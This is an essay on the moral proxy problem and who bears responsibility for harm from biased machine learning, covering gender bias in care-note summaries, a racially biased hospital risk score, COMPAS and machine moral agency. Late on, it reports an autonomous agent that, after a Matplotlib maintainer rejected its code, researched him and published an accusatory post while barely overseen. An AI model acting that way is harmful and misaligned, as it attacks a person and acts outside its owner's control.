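# The moral proxy problem: who is responsible for harm done by biased machine learning systems

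## What the moral proxy problem is

The moral proxy problem, a problem in the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), is the question of whose behalf a machine acts on when it makes a decision that matters morally. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) named the problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. It arises because a machine's decisions can harm people, but few philosophers think the machine itself can be responsible for the harm. The machine seems to act on behalf of some person or group, and often it is not obvious which. The question also covers harm from bias, meaning outputs that systematically disadvantage people of one sex, race or other group.

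Care for older people is one example. Some care services in Britain and the United States use large language models, which are programs that generate text, to summarise social workers' long notes. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Sam Rickman (2025) took notes on 617 older people in London, made otherwise identical male and female versions of each, and had four models summarise both. Google's model Gemma, released in 2024, described one 84-year-old "Mr Smith" as living alone with a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. Given the same notes about "Mrs Smith", it described her as living alone and, despite her limitations, independent and able to manage her personal care. Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference between men and women. This was a research test, so nobody lost any care, but services allocate care according to need, and Rickman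 warns that summaries which play down women's health problems may leave women with less help.

Suppose a council did rely on such a summary, and Mrs Smith got fewer hours of care than a man in her position would have. The candidates for responsibility include the developer (Google, which built the model), the data contributors (the people whose writing it learned from), the deployer (the council that used it) and the user (the social worker who acted on the summary). The last candidate is society at large, since the model may have picked up a way of writing about women that no single author invented.

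### Moral agents and moral proxies

Gemma itself is not on that list because it is not usually considered a moral agent. A moral agent is a being that can be responsible for what it does, and so can appropriately be praised or blamed. Brey (2014) lists the capacities traditionally associated with moral agency: knowing right from wrong, and choosing freely on the basis of considered moral judgments. Ordinary adults have these capacities, but babies lack them and so are not moral agents, even when they cause damage. Most philosophers think present computers are not moral agents either, though some dissent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023).

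A moral proxy is something that makes morally significant decisions on behalf of a person or group. The idea comes from health care, where a relative or friend may decide for a patient who no longer can. *Moral authority and proxy decision-making* points out that international codes, professional guidance and statutes all provide for this arrangement. People who appoint a proxy may hope to keep some control over their lives.

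Jason Millar (2014), in *Technology as moral proxy*, extended the idea to technology. On this view, some devices give "material answers to moral questions" that come up while people are using them, and such a device is a moral proxy acting for a person. Millar (2015), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, developed the argument using the example of an implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm. Whether to attempt resuscitation is a moral question that patients near the end of life may answer differently from their doctors. The defibrillator attempts it if switched on and does nothing if switched off, so the device's setting answers the question. If the patient has no access to the switch, the device may carry out somebody else's answer.

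Millar also takes the standard for a good proxy from medicine. The ideal human proxy makes no decisions and only passes on what the patient would want. Relatives find this hard because they have to set aside their own preferences. A device can fall short for a different reason, by acting for its designers instead of its user. In Millar's example, a child trips and falls in front of a tunnel, and a self-driving car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger, Steve. The car acts for whoever chose its response, so if Google's engineers programmed it to protect the passenger, it acts for Google. Millar calls this paternalistic even if Steve would have made the same choice, because Steve's life is at risk and nobody asked him. Millar therefore argues that designers should leave such settings to users where they reasonably can. The argument doesn't require the car to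 have a mind; it is enough to treat the car as if it were a proxy.

The remedy does not carry over easily to biased systems. The patient with the defibrillator both uses the device and depends on it to live, but Mrs Smith neither chose the summarising model nor operates it. More settings for the user would give her social worker more say without giving her any. As Millar observed, though, a design choice can take the place of somebody's moral decision whether or not anyone noticed making one, and this is also true of biased systems.

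A moral proxy differs from a proxy variable, a statistical term common in writing about biased systems. A proxy variable is an input that stands in for another trait, as a postcode can for race, and does not act on anyone's behalf.

### Low-level and high-level agents

Thoma defines the moral proxy problem as the problem of determining which humans a machine ought to act for in a particular context. She has in mind systems such as self-driving cars, trading programs and robot nurses, which gather information and make decisions without continuous human input but fall short of moral agency. Such systems can be seen as extending the agency of the humans they act for. A relative making decisions for a hospital patient knows whose wishes to carry out, but it is unclear whose wishes a machine should carry out.

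She sorts the possible answers into two groups. Low-level agents are those who would have had to make the individual decision without the machine. Her examples are the owner of a self-driving car, who would otherwise be driving, and a local authority that uses an automated system for health decisions. High-level agents are those who could control the machine's behaviour across many decisions at once, such as designers, distributors, and regulators representing society at large. The groups differ in their relation to the decisions, not in rank or size, so a large hospital is still a low-level agent when the machine does what its own staff used to do.

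The choice between them affects who is responsible for the system, which includes who has to answer for a harm that has already happened, perhaps by paying compensation, and who has to oversee the system from now on. It also affects what Thoma calls decision structuring, which means framing the problem that the designers are trying to solve. For example, if a car is in a dangerous spot on the road, designers who treat it as the driver's proxy will ask what a reasonable driver would do in that one situation. If they treat it as a proxy for a manufacturer or regulator, they will ask what happens in total when thousands of cars with the same program meet thousands of such spots.

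Thoma is mainly interested in decision structuring and says that assigning responsibility is not her primary concern. Her chapter is mostly about how machines should handle risk, though she argues that the result also raises a problem for the view that high-level and low-level agents share responsibility. She does not discuss biased systems. Asking who should answer for Mrs Smith's lost hours of care therefore uses Thoma's vocabulary for a purpose she largely set aside.

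Other writers have also used the idea. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) treats AI systems that carry out tasks for people as representatives of their users, and models them on lawyers, financial advisers and personal assistants. This is a low-level answer about how to design such systems. Zoë Porter had already applied the two levels to responsibility in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021). Porter calls the people who delegate a task to a system "principals". Low-level principals delegate the task on the ground, while high-level principals design the system, set its limits and approve it for that use.

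The two purposes need not have the same answer. Thoma expects much of the responsibility to fall on those whose proxy the machine is, but she describes an exception. Designers might do their best to build a machine that decides as its users would want, without giving the users any control over it. The framing is then low-level, yet most of the responsibility should arguably stay with the designers. A tool for summarising care notes could easily be like this. Its makers may have tried hard to imitate a good social worker, and the social worker who uses it may be unable to change how it writes.

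Most of the candidates for responsibility in Mrs Smith's case fit the scheme. Users and deployers are low-level agents, because the social worker would have read or summarised the notes and the council would have made the decision about care. The developer is a high-level agent, because one change to the model alters every summary it later produces. Society is also a high-level agent, but only through the regulators who act for it. Society does not control a model in Thoma's sense just because the model reproduces its ordinary ways of talking about women. Whether society shares responsibility for the result is a separate question.

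Data contributors fit neither group. Someone whose old web page or case file became training data would not have faced the decision about Mrs Smith and has no power over the decisions the model makes now, and nobody builds a care tool to decide on that person's behalf. Yet their words may have helped produce the bias. The scheme sorts people by whom a machine could be acting for, so it leaves out those who contributed to a harm in another way. This hardly matters for questions of design, but it limits the scheme's use for questions of responsibility.

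### What "responsible" can mean

The word "responsible" has several meanings, and in a single accident each can apply to a different person. Suppose a father takes his two children to visit a neighbour. The fourteen-year-old whispers to the three-year-old that it would be funny to pull the tablecloth, the three-year-old pulls it, and a teapot breaks. The three-year-old is causally responsible because pulling the cloth broke the teapot. The teenager is blameworthy, which means being a fitting target of blame for something one did or failed to do. Most people would expect the father to pay for the teapot even if he had no chance to step in. This is liability, a duty to make good a loss. It may be legal or only moral, and it can exist without blame. If the family is coming back next week, the neighbour would do well to put the new teapot on a high shelf. This is forward-looking responsibility,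 the duty to prevent or correct harm from now on, and the neighbour can have it without having done anything wrong.

In real cases the same person often has several of these kinds of responsibility at once, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the concepts overlap and that philosophers still disagree about their boundaries. Distinguishing them is still useful, because "the council is responsible" could mean that its decision led to the loss of care, that it behaved badly, that it owes Mrs Smith something, or that it has to fix the system. Someone who denies that the council behaved badly can consistently hold that it should reassess her needs tomorrow. Porter similarly distinguishes tracing a harm to the people who delegated to a system from blaming them for it. Tracing a harm identifies whose conduct is open to moral judgment, but those people may be judged to have been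 justified in taking the risk.

Blame has the strictest requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists three that most accounts share: a causal connection to the outcome, normally with some control over it; knowledge of the possible consequences; and freedom to act otherwise. *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* combines control and freedom, which leaves two conditions. The control condition is that the person could have influenced the outcome, and the knowledge condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what might happen. Neither is a general requirement for the other kinds of responsibility. The father in the story, for example, pays even though he could not have stopped what happened with the tablecloth and did not foresee it.

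Automation can shift control from one group of people to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of public offices where computers now largely decide on student loans, benefits and speeding tickets. Officials who used to weigh individual cases have lost much of their discretion to the managers and computer experts who turn policy into software. In Thoma's terms, control has moved from low-level agents to high-level ones. Low-level agents may still keep some control. For example, a social worker who is shown a summary of Mrs Smith's case may be able to open the original notes, if there is time.

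It is harder for that social worker to know that a summary is biased. In Rickman's test, the differences between men and women came mostly from what Gemma left out, and only rarely from invented diagnoses. Every sentence in such a summary can be accurate, and the bias shows only in comparison with the summary a man with the same needs would have got, which the social worker never sees. A developer or a council can make that comparison by running the model twice on the same notes, changing only the person's sex, so it is fairer to expect them to know about the bias.

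What people should have known also changes with time. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, code that copies itself, and lost control of it when it spread much faster than he had expected. Worms were then so new that one could reasonably ask whether he had been negligent at all, but nobody would accept that excuse today. Similarly, Rickman published the results on the care notes in August 2025, together with the code for the test, so a council that has since used the same model on its case notes without checking it would struggle to plead ignorance.

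## How bias enters a system: the case of a hospital risk score

A test like Rickman's shows that a system's output differs between men and women, but it can't show which development step produced the difference. Outsiders can rarely find out, because companies usually keep their training data and methods private. A score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care is an exception. Researchers obtained its inputs, predictions and the patients' later medical records, and traced the bias to one design decision.

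### How a system learns from examples

Developers often train a system by supervised learning. They give it many past cases, each with features, which are the facts the system may use, and a label, which is the answer it should learn to give. Gabbrielle Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias* gives the example of a program that distinguishes skis from snowboards by their length and width. Given a new object, the program finds the five most similar objects in its training data and applies the label that most of them have. Developers don't have to write a rule that skis are long and thin, and they then test the program on objects that were not in its training data.

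A program that sorts people can work the same way. If most of the older people in the training data are labeled "bad with computers", the program will give the next older person that label, even though its code contains no stereotype about age.

The data could end up like this for several reasons. Older people may really be worse with computers on average, perhaps because of how society has treated them, in which case even careful data collection will reproduce the pattern. The sample may be unrepresentative, as in Johnson's example of a programmer who collects data at a library on the day teenagers are there teaching care home residents to use social media. The person labelling the data may be prejudiced and mark older people down whatever their skills. In medicine, a measuring device can have a similar effect. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*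 gives the example of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen and vary in accuracy across racial groups because of differences in skin.

Some bias has nothing to do with how the data were collected. Developers choose what a system should predict, and they may choose something easy to measure instead of what they care about. Testing the system against the same measure won't reveal the problem. Bias can also come from how an organisation uses a system. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson 2022) describes how Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order. The boards hired teachers late, and the classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait an extra two weeks. Most pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. The data were correct, and alphabetical order would have been harmless at a conference registration desk, but it was unfair as a way to ration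 something scarce.

Johnson explains why removing sensitive traits such as race from the inputs often fails to prevent bias. The program's task is to find whatever best predicts the label, and if race is correlated with the label, so are the things that go with race. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, the program can use postcodes as a proxy variable for race. Removing the proxy variables too may make the predictions less accurate. Johnson's example is a philosophy department that hires on publication record. Women write only about 14–16% of published papers in the field, so this criterion puts them at a disadvantage, but a committee that ignored publications would lose what looks like useful evidence about candidates. Johnson concludes that no purely algorithmic solution exists, because the standards of accuracy come from an unequal society.

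### A score for choosing patients

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial scores to find the patients who will benefit most. Industry estimates suggest that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used. The paper does not name the product, but *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (KFF Health News, 2019) identified the seller as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

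The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and studied primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The score ranked patients every year. Those above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. If a patient was above the 55th, their doctor received some background information and a prompt to consider enrolling them. The researchers compared the scores with how ill the patients were, using diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings.

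Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia were also more severe. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to qualify for the same help.

The bias came from the label, which was the cost of each patient's care over the coming year. The developer had trained the score to predict this cost from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, for example, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But spending reflects the care people receive, and Black patients received less care for the same level of illness.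 Their care cost $1,801 a year less on average than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. So when a Black patient and a white patient had the same predicted cost, the Black patient was likely to be sicker, and this would have been true even if the score had predicted cost perfectly.

Every patient in the study had insurance, so a lack of insurance can't explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research that suggests other explanations. Poorer patients may struggle to arrange transport, childcare or time off work. Many Black patients have less trust in the health system, and some doctors judge Black patients' pain differently. In one trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

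Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. To estimate what their share would be without the disparity, the researchers ran a simulation. They repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The share rose to 46.5%. This figure shows how large the disparity was, but a real score could not be expected to reach it, because the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which cannot be known in advance.

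### What happened when the label changed

The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, without race and in the same way except for the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would be active that year. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

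| What the model predicted | Black patients' share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding ill ones, so whether the change was an improvement depends on what the programme is for. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice, since the programme was partly meant to save money. It was also the usual choice in the industry, and non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies had built similar tools. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this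 one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost, so its evaluation could not have found the problem.

Doctors made the final decision about many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked randomly among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

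After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated it on its own national data from about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With the rest of the model unchanged, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The researchers agreed to keep working with the developer, without pay, to improve a future version.

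New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive on 25 October 2019, the day after the study came out. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*, they told the company to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it. Optum thanked the researchers for confirming that its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", as NBC News reported in *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm*. This was true, but it did not answer the criticism of using predicted cost to decide who needed care. Milliman, a competing vendor, later tested two of its own diagnosis-based models and reported no sign of racial bias by the study's definition. A company's test of its own products is weak evidence that they are fair, but it shows that vendors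 can run this kind of check.

Later research has found ways to detect and reduce the problem that need less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the biased label in the study's data from only 1,024 patient records. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used a synthetic version of the data, released by Obermeyer's team, to train two models to predict cost. One used all the available variables, while the other left out past spending and demographic details such as race. The smaller model selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients, however many places the programme had.

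This result seems odd, because extra information usually improves a prediction. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain it with an example from policing. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area, where an offence is more likely to lead to arrest. That person has probably committed fewer offences. A model trained to predict arrests will still rate them as the higher risk, and it will be right about arrests, because the police are more likely to arrest them again. Adding people's location therefore improves the model's predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime. Similarly, past spending helps a model predict future spending partly because it indicates who has good access to care. Johnson's trade-off between accuracy and removing proxy variables therefore doesn't always hold, because when the label is flawed, removing an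 input can make the system both fairer and better at predicting the outcome that matters.

### What each party contributed

Several groups had a hand in the disparity, and their power to change it varied a great deal.

| Party | What it contributed | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Chose future cost as the label | The label and the inputs. It also had the data to compare scores with illness by race. |
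| Hospitals (deployers) | Relied on the score to identify patients with the greatest needs | Which score they used, where they set the cut-offs, and whether they checked scores against their own medical records |
| Doctors (users) | Decided whether to enrol the patients referred to them. Some may also have treated Black patients in ways that lowered their recorded costs. | Individual enrolment decisions, and how they treated their own patients |
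| Patients in the data (data contributors) | Supplied insurance claims that recorded the care they had received | Almost nothing. Some might have sought more care, but often the obstacles were outside their control. |
| Wider society | Allowed unequal access to care to persist, along with the poverty and mistrust behind it | Access to care, and the rules that developers and hospitals must follow |

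The developer could correct every score at once by changing the label. Doctors could only correct cases one at a time, and patients below the 55th percentile were not referred to them. In Thoma's terms, the developer was the high-level agent. The developer trained the score on national data, so most of the patients in it had no connection with this hospital. They could not have known that their claims would help decide who got a nurse in another city.

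The table shows what each party could have done, not what each should have done. Stinson similarly distinguishes where a bias is located in a system from who is responsible for it. The problem lay in the label, but this does not show that the developer was careless in choosing it, especially when most of the industry had chosen the same one.

### Why two fairness tests can disagree

The hospital score was fair when judged by cost but not when judged by illness. Fairness tests can also conflict when everyone agrees on which outcome to predict. The best-known example is COMPAS, a tool that many American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Officials consult it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly flagged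 Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and more often mislabelled white defendants as low risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

Both claims can be true at once. The table uses invented numbers for two groups of 100 people. In both groups, the reoffending rate is 60% for people scored as high risk and 20% for those scored as low risk.

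| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored high risk | 50 | 25 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 30 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
| Scored low risk | 50 | 75 |
| Low-risk people who reoffend | 10 (20%) | 15 (20%) |
| Total who reoffend | 40 | 30 |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly scored high risk | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Reoffenders wrongly scored low risk | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

A judge can read "high risk" in the same way for both groups. But someone in group A who will never reoffend is more than twice as likely to get that label as a similar person in group B. The difference arises because more people in group A reoffend. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of its high-risk people who reoffend, and *m* the share of its reoffenders whom the score misses. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly scored high risk is then:

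*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

For group A this is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75, or 33%. If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but a different *p*, this percentage must differ between them, unless the score never wrongly flags anyone or misses every reoffender. Computer scientists proved general versions of this result soon after ProPublica's article. A court could even out the error rates by using a stricter cut-off for group A, but "high risk" would then mean something different in each group.

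Philosophers disagree about which measure matters. Hedden (2021) argues that calibration is the only proposed statistical measure that fairness requires, because without it the same score would support different conclusions about people in different groups. Lazar and Stone (2023) think a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developer could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Green and Hu (2018) hold that a conflict between statistics does not make fairness impossible.

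Calibration is also only as useful as the label is accurate. Criminal risk tools generally learn from arrests or convictions, because nobody has a full record of who commits crimes. If the police arrest members of one group more readily, a score can be perfectly calibrated for arrests and still overstate how much crime that group commits. Better labels would correct this error, as they did in the hospital case, but the two fairness measures would still conflict if the groups' true rates of offending differed.

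### When a disparity is a wrong

Since the measures can conflict, an unequal result does not by itself show that anyone has done wrong. *Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* (2025), a paper in the journal Bioethics, illustrates this with a case called Bank Loan. A bank's algorithm approves fewer loans for members of an ethnic minority, which adds to racial inequality in wealth. The gap disappears after accounting for income, assets, education and credit history. Discrimination in schools, housing and work has left members of the minority worse off on these factors, and therefore less likely to repay. Some people would call the algorithm unbiased because its predictions are accurate, while others would call it biased because it makes an unjust situation worse.

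The paper distinguishes two meanings of "biased". An algorithm is biased in the descriptive sense if its predictions are more accurate for some groups than for others. It is biased in the wrongful sense if this difference in accuracy also makes it wrong, in at least one respect, to use the algorithm for everyone. Descriptive bias need not be wrongful. Suppose that human graders detect 90% of serious cases of a diabetic eye disease, while a new algorithm detects 97% in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else. The algorithm is less accurate for the first group, but that group is still better off with it than with human graders.

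*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* then argues that people should be careful about publicly accusing algorithms of bias. In a law, an official guideline or a protest, calling an algorithm biased amounts to demanding that someone fix it, stop using it or compensate its victims. On this view, such a demand is authoritarian if the other side could reasonably disagree with it. Disagreement counts as reasonable only if it would remain when both sides had good evidence and reasoned flawlessly. But the usual definitions of algorithmic bias rely on two ideas that, according to the paper, people can reasonably reject: that inequality is unjust in itself, and that any action which adds to an injustice is wrong. Taylor Swift's ticket sales may widen unjust inequalities in wealth, for example, but it is hard to believe that she does wrong by selling tickets.

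The paper therefore proposes a narrower definition with three conditions. The algorithm must be less accurate for the group in question. Its use must lead to a result that even the most permissive reasonable theory of justice would condemn. And its users must have failed in their responsibilities in a way that nobody could reasonably deny. The eye-disease algorithm would meet this standard if it detected only 89% of cases in one group, because doctors who used it on those patients would give them worse care than they could get without it. The Bank Loan algorithm probably would not, since its predictions are no less accurate for the minority.

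An obvious objection is that this excuses almost every algorithm. Libertarians, for instance, hold that a distribution is unjust only if it results from force, theft or deception, so they could accept nearly any disparity. The paper replies that libertarians would still object to the 89% algorithm, because patients expect the normal standard of care and would have been deceived. It adds that some inequalities go back to slavery and legal segregation, which libertarians also condemn. The first reply is convincing for medicine, where an accepted standard of care exists. The second is weaker, because it would be very difficult to trace a particular bank's lending decisions to a particular historical theft. The paper also describes the demand for change as an exercise of power but says less about the bank's power. Applicants who are refused a loan have not agreed to the algorithm either, and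 they too might reasonably object to it.

It is unclear whether the hospital score would count as biased under this definition. The score was less accurate for Black patients as a prediction of illness, but not as a prediction of cost. The programme was an addition to ordinary care, so under a permissive theory of justice, the patients left out might still have had enough. The last condition also concerns only the users of an algorithm, but here the developer chose the label. If the hospital and its doctors had relied on an industry-standard score in good faith, they might not have failed in any responsibility. The score would then not count as biased, even if the developer had been careless.

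## Why the AI system is not held responsible

The hospital score ranked the patients, so it was causally responsible for who got extra care, but hardly anyone would blame it. The usual argument for not blaming an AI system has two premises:

1. Only a being with certain capacities can be a moral agent, and so deserve blame.
2. Present AI systems lack at least one of these capacities.

If both premises are true, current AI systems cannot deserve blame. Philosophers who accept the argument disagree about which capacities blame requires. The main candidates are consciousness, the ability to respond to moral reasons, and having values that a designer did not simply set.

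The argument is about blame, which is separate from liability. A legislature could in principle make a machine liable for the harm it causes. But current AI systems own nothing they could use to compensate anyone, as Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) point out in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*.

Anyone who argues that an AI system isn't responsible for bias has to identify something that people have and the system lacks. It isn't enough that the system is made of mathematics. Some computer scientists argue that an algorithm is only mathematics, and a formula can't be sexist. *The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) notes that this moves responsibility for bias to the people who develop, test and deploy the system. But many AI researchers also believe that the human mind is an algorithm, and the two beliefs together imply that people can't be biased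 either, which is absurd.

### Consciousness and the ability to suffer

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who writes about autonomous weapons, argues that a machine can't be responsible because it can't suffer punishment. Deleting a program that has done harm does not punish it if the program feels nothing.

Carissa Véliz argues that moral agency requires sentience, the capacity to feel. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of her argument, working out for oneself what is right requires some feel for pleasure and pain, and being guided by other people's moral claims requires understanding that they can suffer. People who have never given birth can still sympathise with someone in labour by extrapolating from pain they have felt, but an algorithm has never felt anything from which it could extrapolate.

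Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, first objects that consciousness is not enough for responsibility, since young children and people with dementia are conscious and we don't usually blame them. This is true, but Véliz's argument only requires consciousness to be necessary. The second objection is more serious. People blame and boycott a company that pumps sewage into a river, although nobody thinks the company itself feels anything. Courts punish companies too. If this practice makes sense, then neither consciousness nor the ability to suffer is necessary for responsibility.

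Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, objects on different grounds, arguing that people are good at telling who is a moral agent but can't check whether anyone else is conscious, so consciousness can't be part of what they are judging. Because we can reasonably assume that other humans are conscious, Gudmunsen restricts the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much less certain. But a condition can be real and still be hard to check, so the argument is a better reason not to use consciousness as a practical test than to think it doesn't matter.

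### The comparison with companies

The example of the company can also support an argument for machine responsibility, which Christian List has defended. People create both companies and machines to pursue some goal. Courtenage sets out how each might meet three conditions for responsibility.

| Condition | How a company can meet it | How a machine might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Its committees and voting rules compare options and choose one | It ranks the available actions and carries one out |
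| Intention | Its plans, budgets and policies describe the world and its goals | Its memory and databases do the same job |
| Knowledge of harm | Its policies define harms such as bribery or discrimination | Its rules or training examples define the harms it should avoid |

On this view, a suitably organised company can be responsible even when no single employee is, and a suitably built machine could be too. Whether any actual machine qualifies depends on how it works. The comparison therefore gives a reason to doubt the first premise if that premise requires consciousness, but it does not settle the second.

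One weakness of comparing AI systems to companies is that companies contain people. Stephanie Collins argues that responsibility requires moral self-awareness, a felt recognition that "I will do wrong". A company has no such feeling itself, but its members can have it while acting for the company, whereas a machine has no members. Punishment also works on companies through people, because fines and boycotts worry directors, shareholders and staff, who can then change what the company does.

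Courtenage rejects the demand for consciousness but argues that machines still differ from companies, because designers control a machine's choices. Suppose X wants Z to suffer and secretly blocks every option of Y's that would spare Z. If Y wants to hurt Z anyway and picks one of the remaining options, Y can still be responsible. But if X manipulates Y's beliefs and desires until Y can't even conceive of sparing Z, Y is not responsible, even though Y does exactly what Y wants, because those wants are really X's. Courtenage compares designing a machine to the second case, since designers give it its goals and its way of choosing between actions so that it will do what they built it for. Founders design companies too, but a company's choices depend on its human members, who can choose freely.

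The difficulty with this argument is that nobody chooses their starting values. Parents, schools and genes shape people long before they can object, yet we still blame adults for what they do. The argument therefore has to distinguish ordinary influence from the kind of control that excuses someone from blame. Courtenage accepts that a loose enough design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible.

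The hospital score did not come close to having values of its own, because its developer chose the one quantity it would predict. Language models are harder to classify because they pick up many patterns from their training text that no engineer chose, such as describing Mr and Mrs Smith differently. But an unintended pattern is not enough to count as a value of the model's own. The model would presumably also need some ability to examine the pattern and reject it.

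### Responding to moral reasons

A moral agent must also be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A manager who learns that a hiring test is unfair to women has a reason to drop it, and we blame a manager who understands this but keeps using the test. The hospital score could not respond to such a reason, because nothing in its calculations could represent the fact that cost was an unfair measure of need.

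Gudmunsen argues that machines can respond to moral reasons in principle, but that the usual ways of building such a machine stop it from being autonomous. Engineers could build a machine that follows human moral judgments, but it would be deferring to those humans, like a person who does the right thing only because a rulebook says so. A machine left to develop its own values would be more autonomous, but might not respond to moral reasons at all. Gudmunsen concludes that no artificial system is yet a moral agent, and that the most promising way to create one would be to let artificial organisms evolve both autonomy and the ability to respond to moral reasons, as humans did.

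The second premise seems harder to defend for language models than for older systems. Language models can explain why a measure is unfair, and they may change their answer when a user gives them a good reason. Someone who thinks moral agency only requires responding appropriately to reasons could take this as evidence that some systems are approaching it. But Gudmunsen's argument suggests that these models may still be deferring to people, because they learned what counts as a good reason from human writing and from their developers' training.

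AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make the question more pressing. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the bioethicist Adam Schiavi (2026) discusses an agent built with the OpenClaw platform that submitted code to Matplotlib, a programming library. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, the agent researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The person who ran the agent later told Shambaugh anonymously that it had acted on its own with little oversight.

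Schiavi accepts both premises. An agent can produce reasons for what it did and simulate regret, but Schiavi thinks it can't truly bear a sanction, repair the damage or ask for forgiveness. Schiavi also warns that treating agents as legal persons would encourage "responsibility laundering", in which people avoid blame by saying the bot did it. Schiavi proposes instead that every agent have a named human owner who sets limits on what it may do, can always stop it, and answers for its actions. The warning is a good reason to hold owners responsible, but it doesn't show that agents lack the capacities for moral agency, since owners shouldn't escape blame even if agents had them.

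### Agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders reject the first premise in a different way, arguing in a 2004 paper that moral agency does not require a mind. For them, an agent is anything that interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without being prompted, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether something qualifies depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to look at. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can do moral good or evil. Observers can judge a moral agent by setting a threshold for acceptable behaviour and checking whether its actions stay within that threshold.

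A scoring system that kept retraining itself on data from new patients might count as a moral agent on this view. The threshold could be a limit on how much sicker Black patients may be than white patients with the same score. If the system crossed the limit, its operators could modify, disconnect or delete it without supposing that it felt guilty.

Floridi and Sanders, however, separate being the source of a moral harm from being responsible for it. They hold that machines can only be the source, so they are not saying that anyone should blame the score. Floridi's *Artificial agents and their moral nature* likewise describes artificial agents that are moral without necessarily having free will, mental states or responsibility. Most philosophers define a moral agent as something that can be responsible, so the disagreement is partly about the definition. Philosophers are still debating the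 theory. *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026) assesses it as a basis for attributing moral agency to AI agents.

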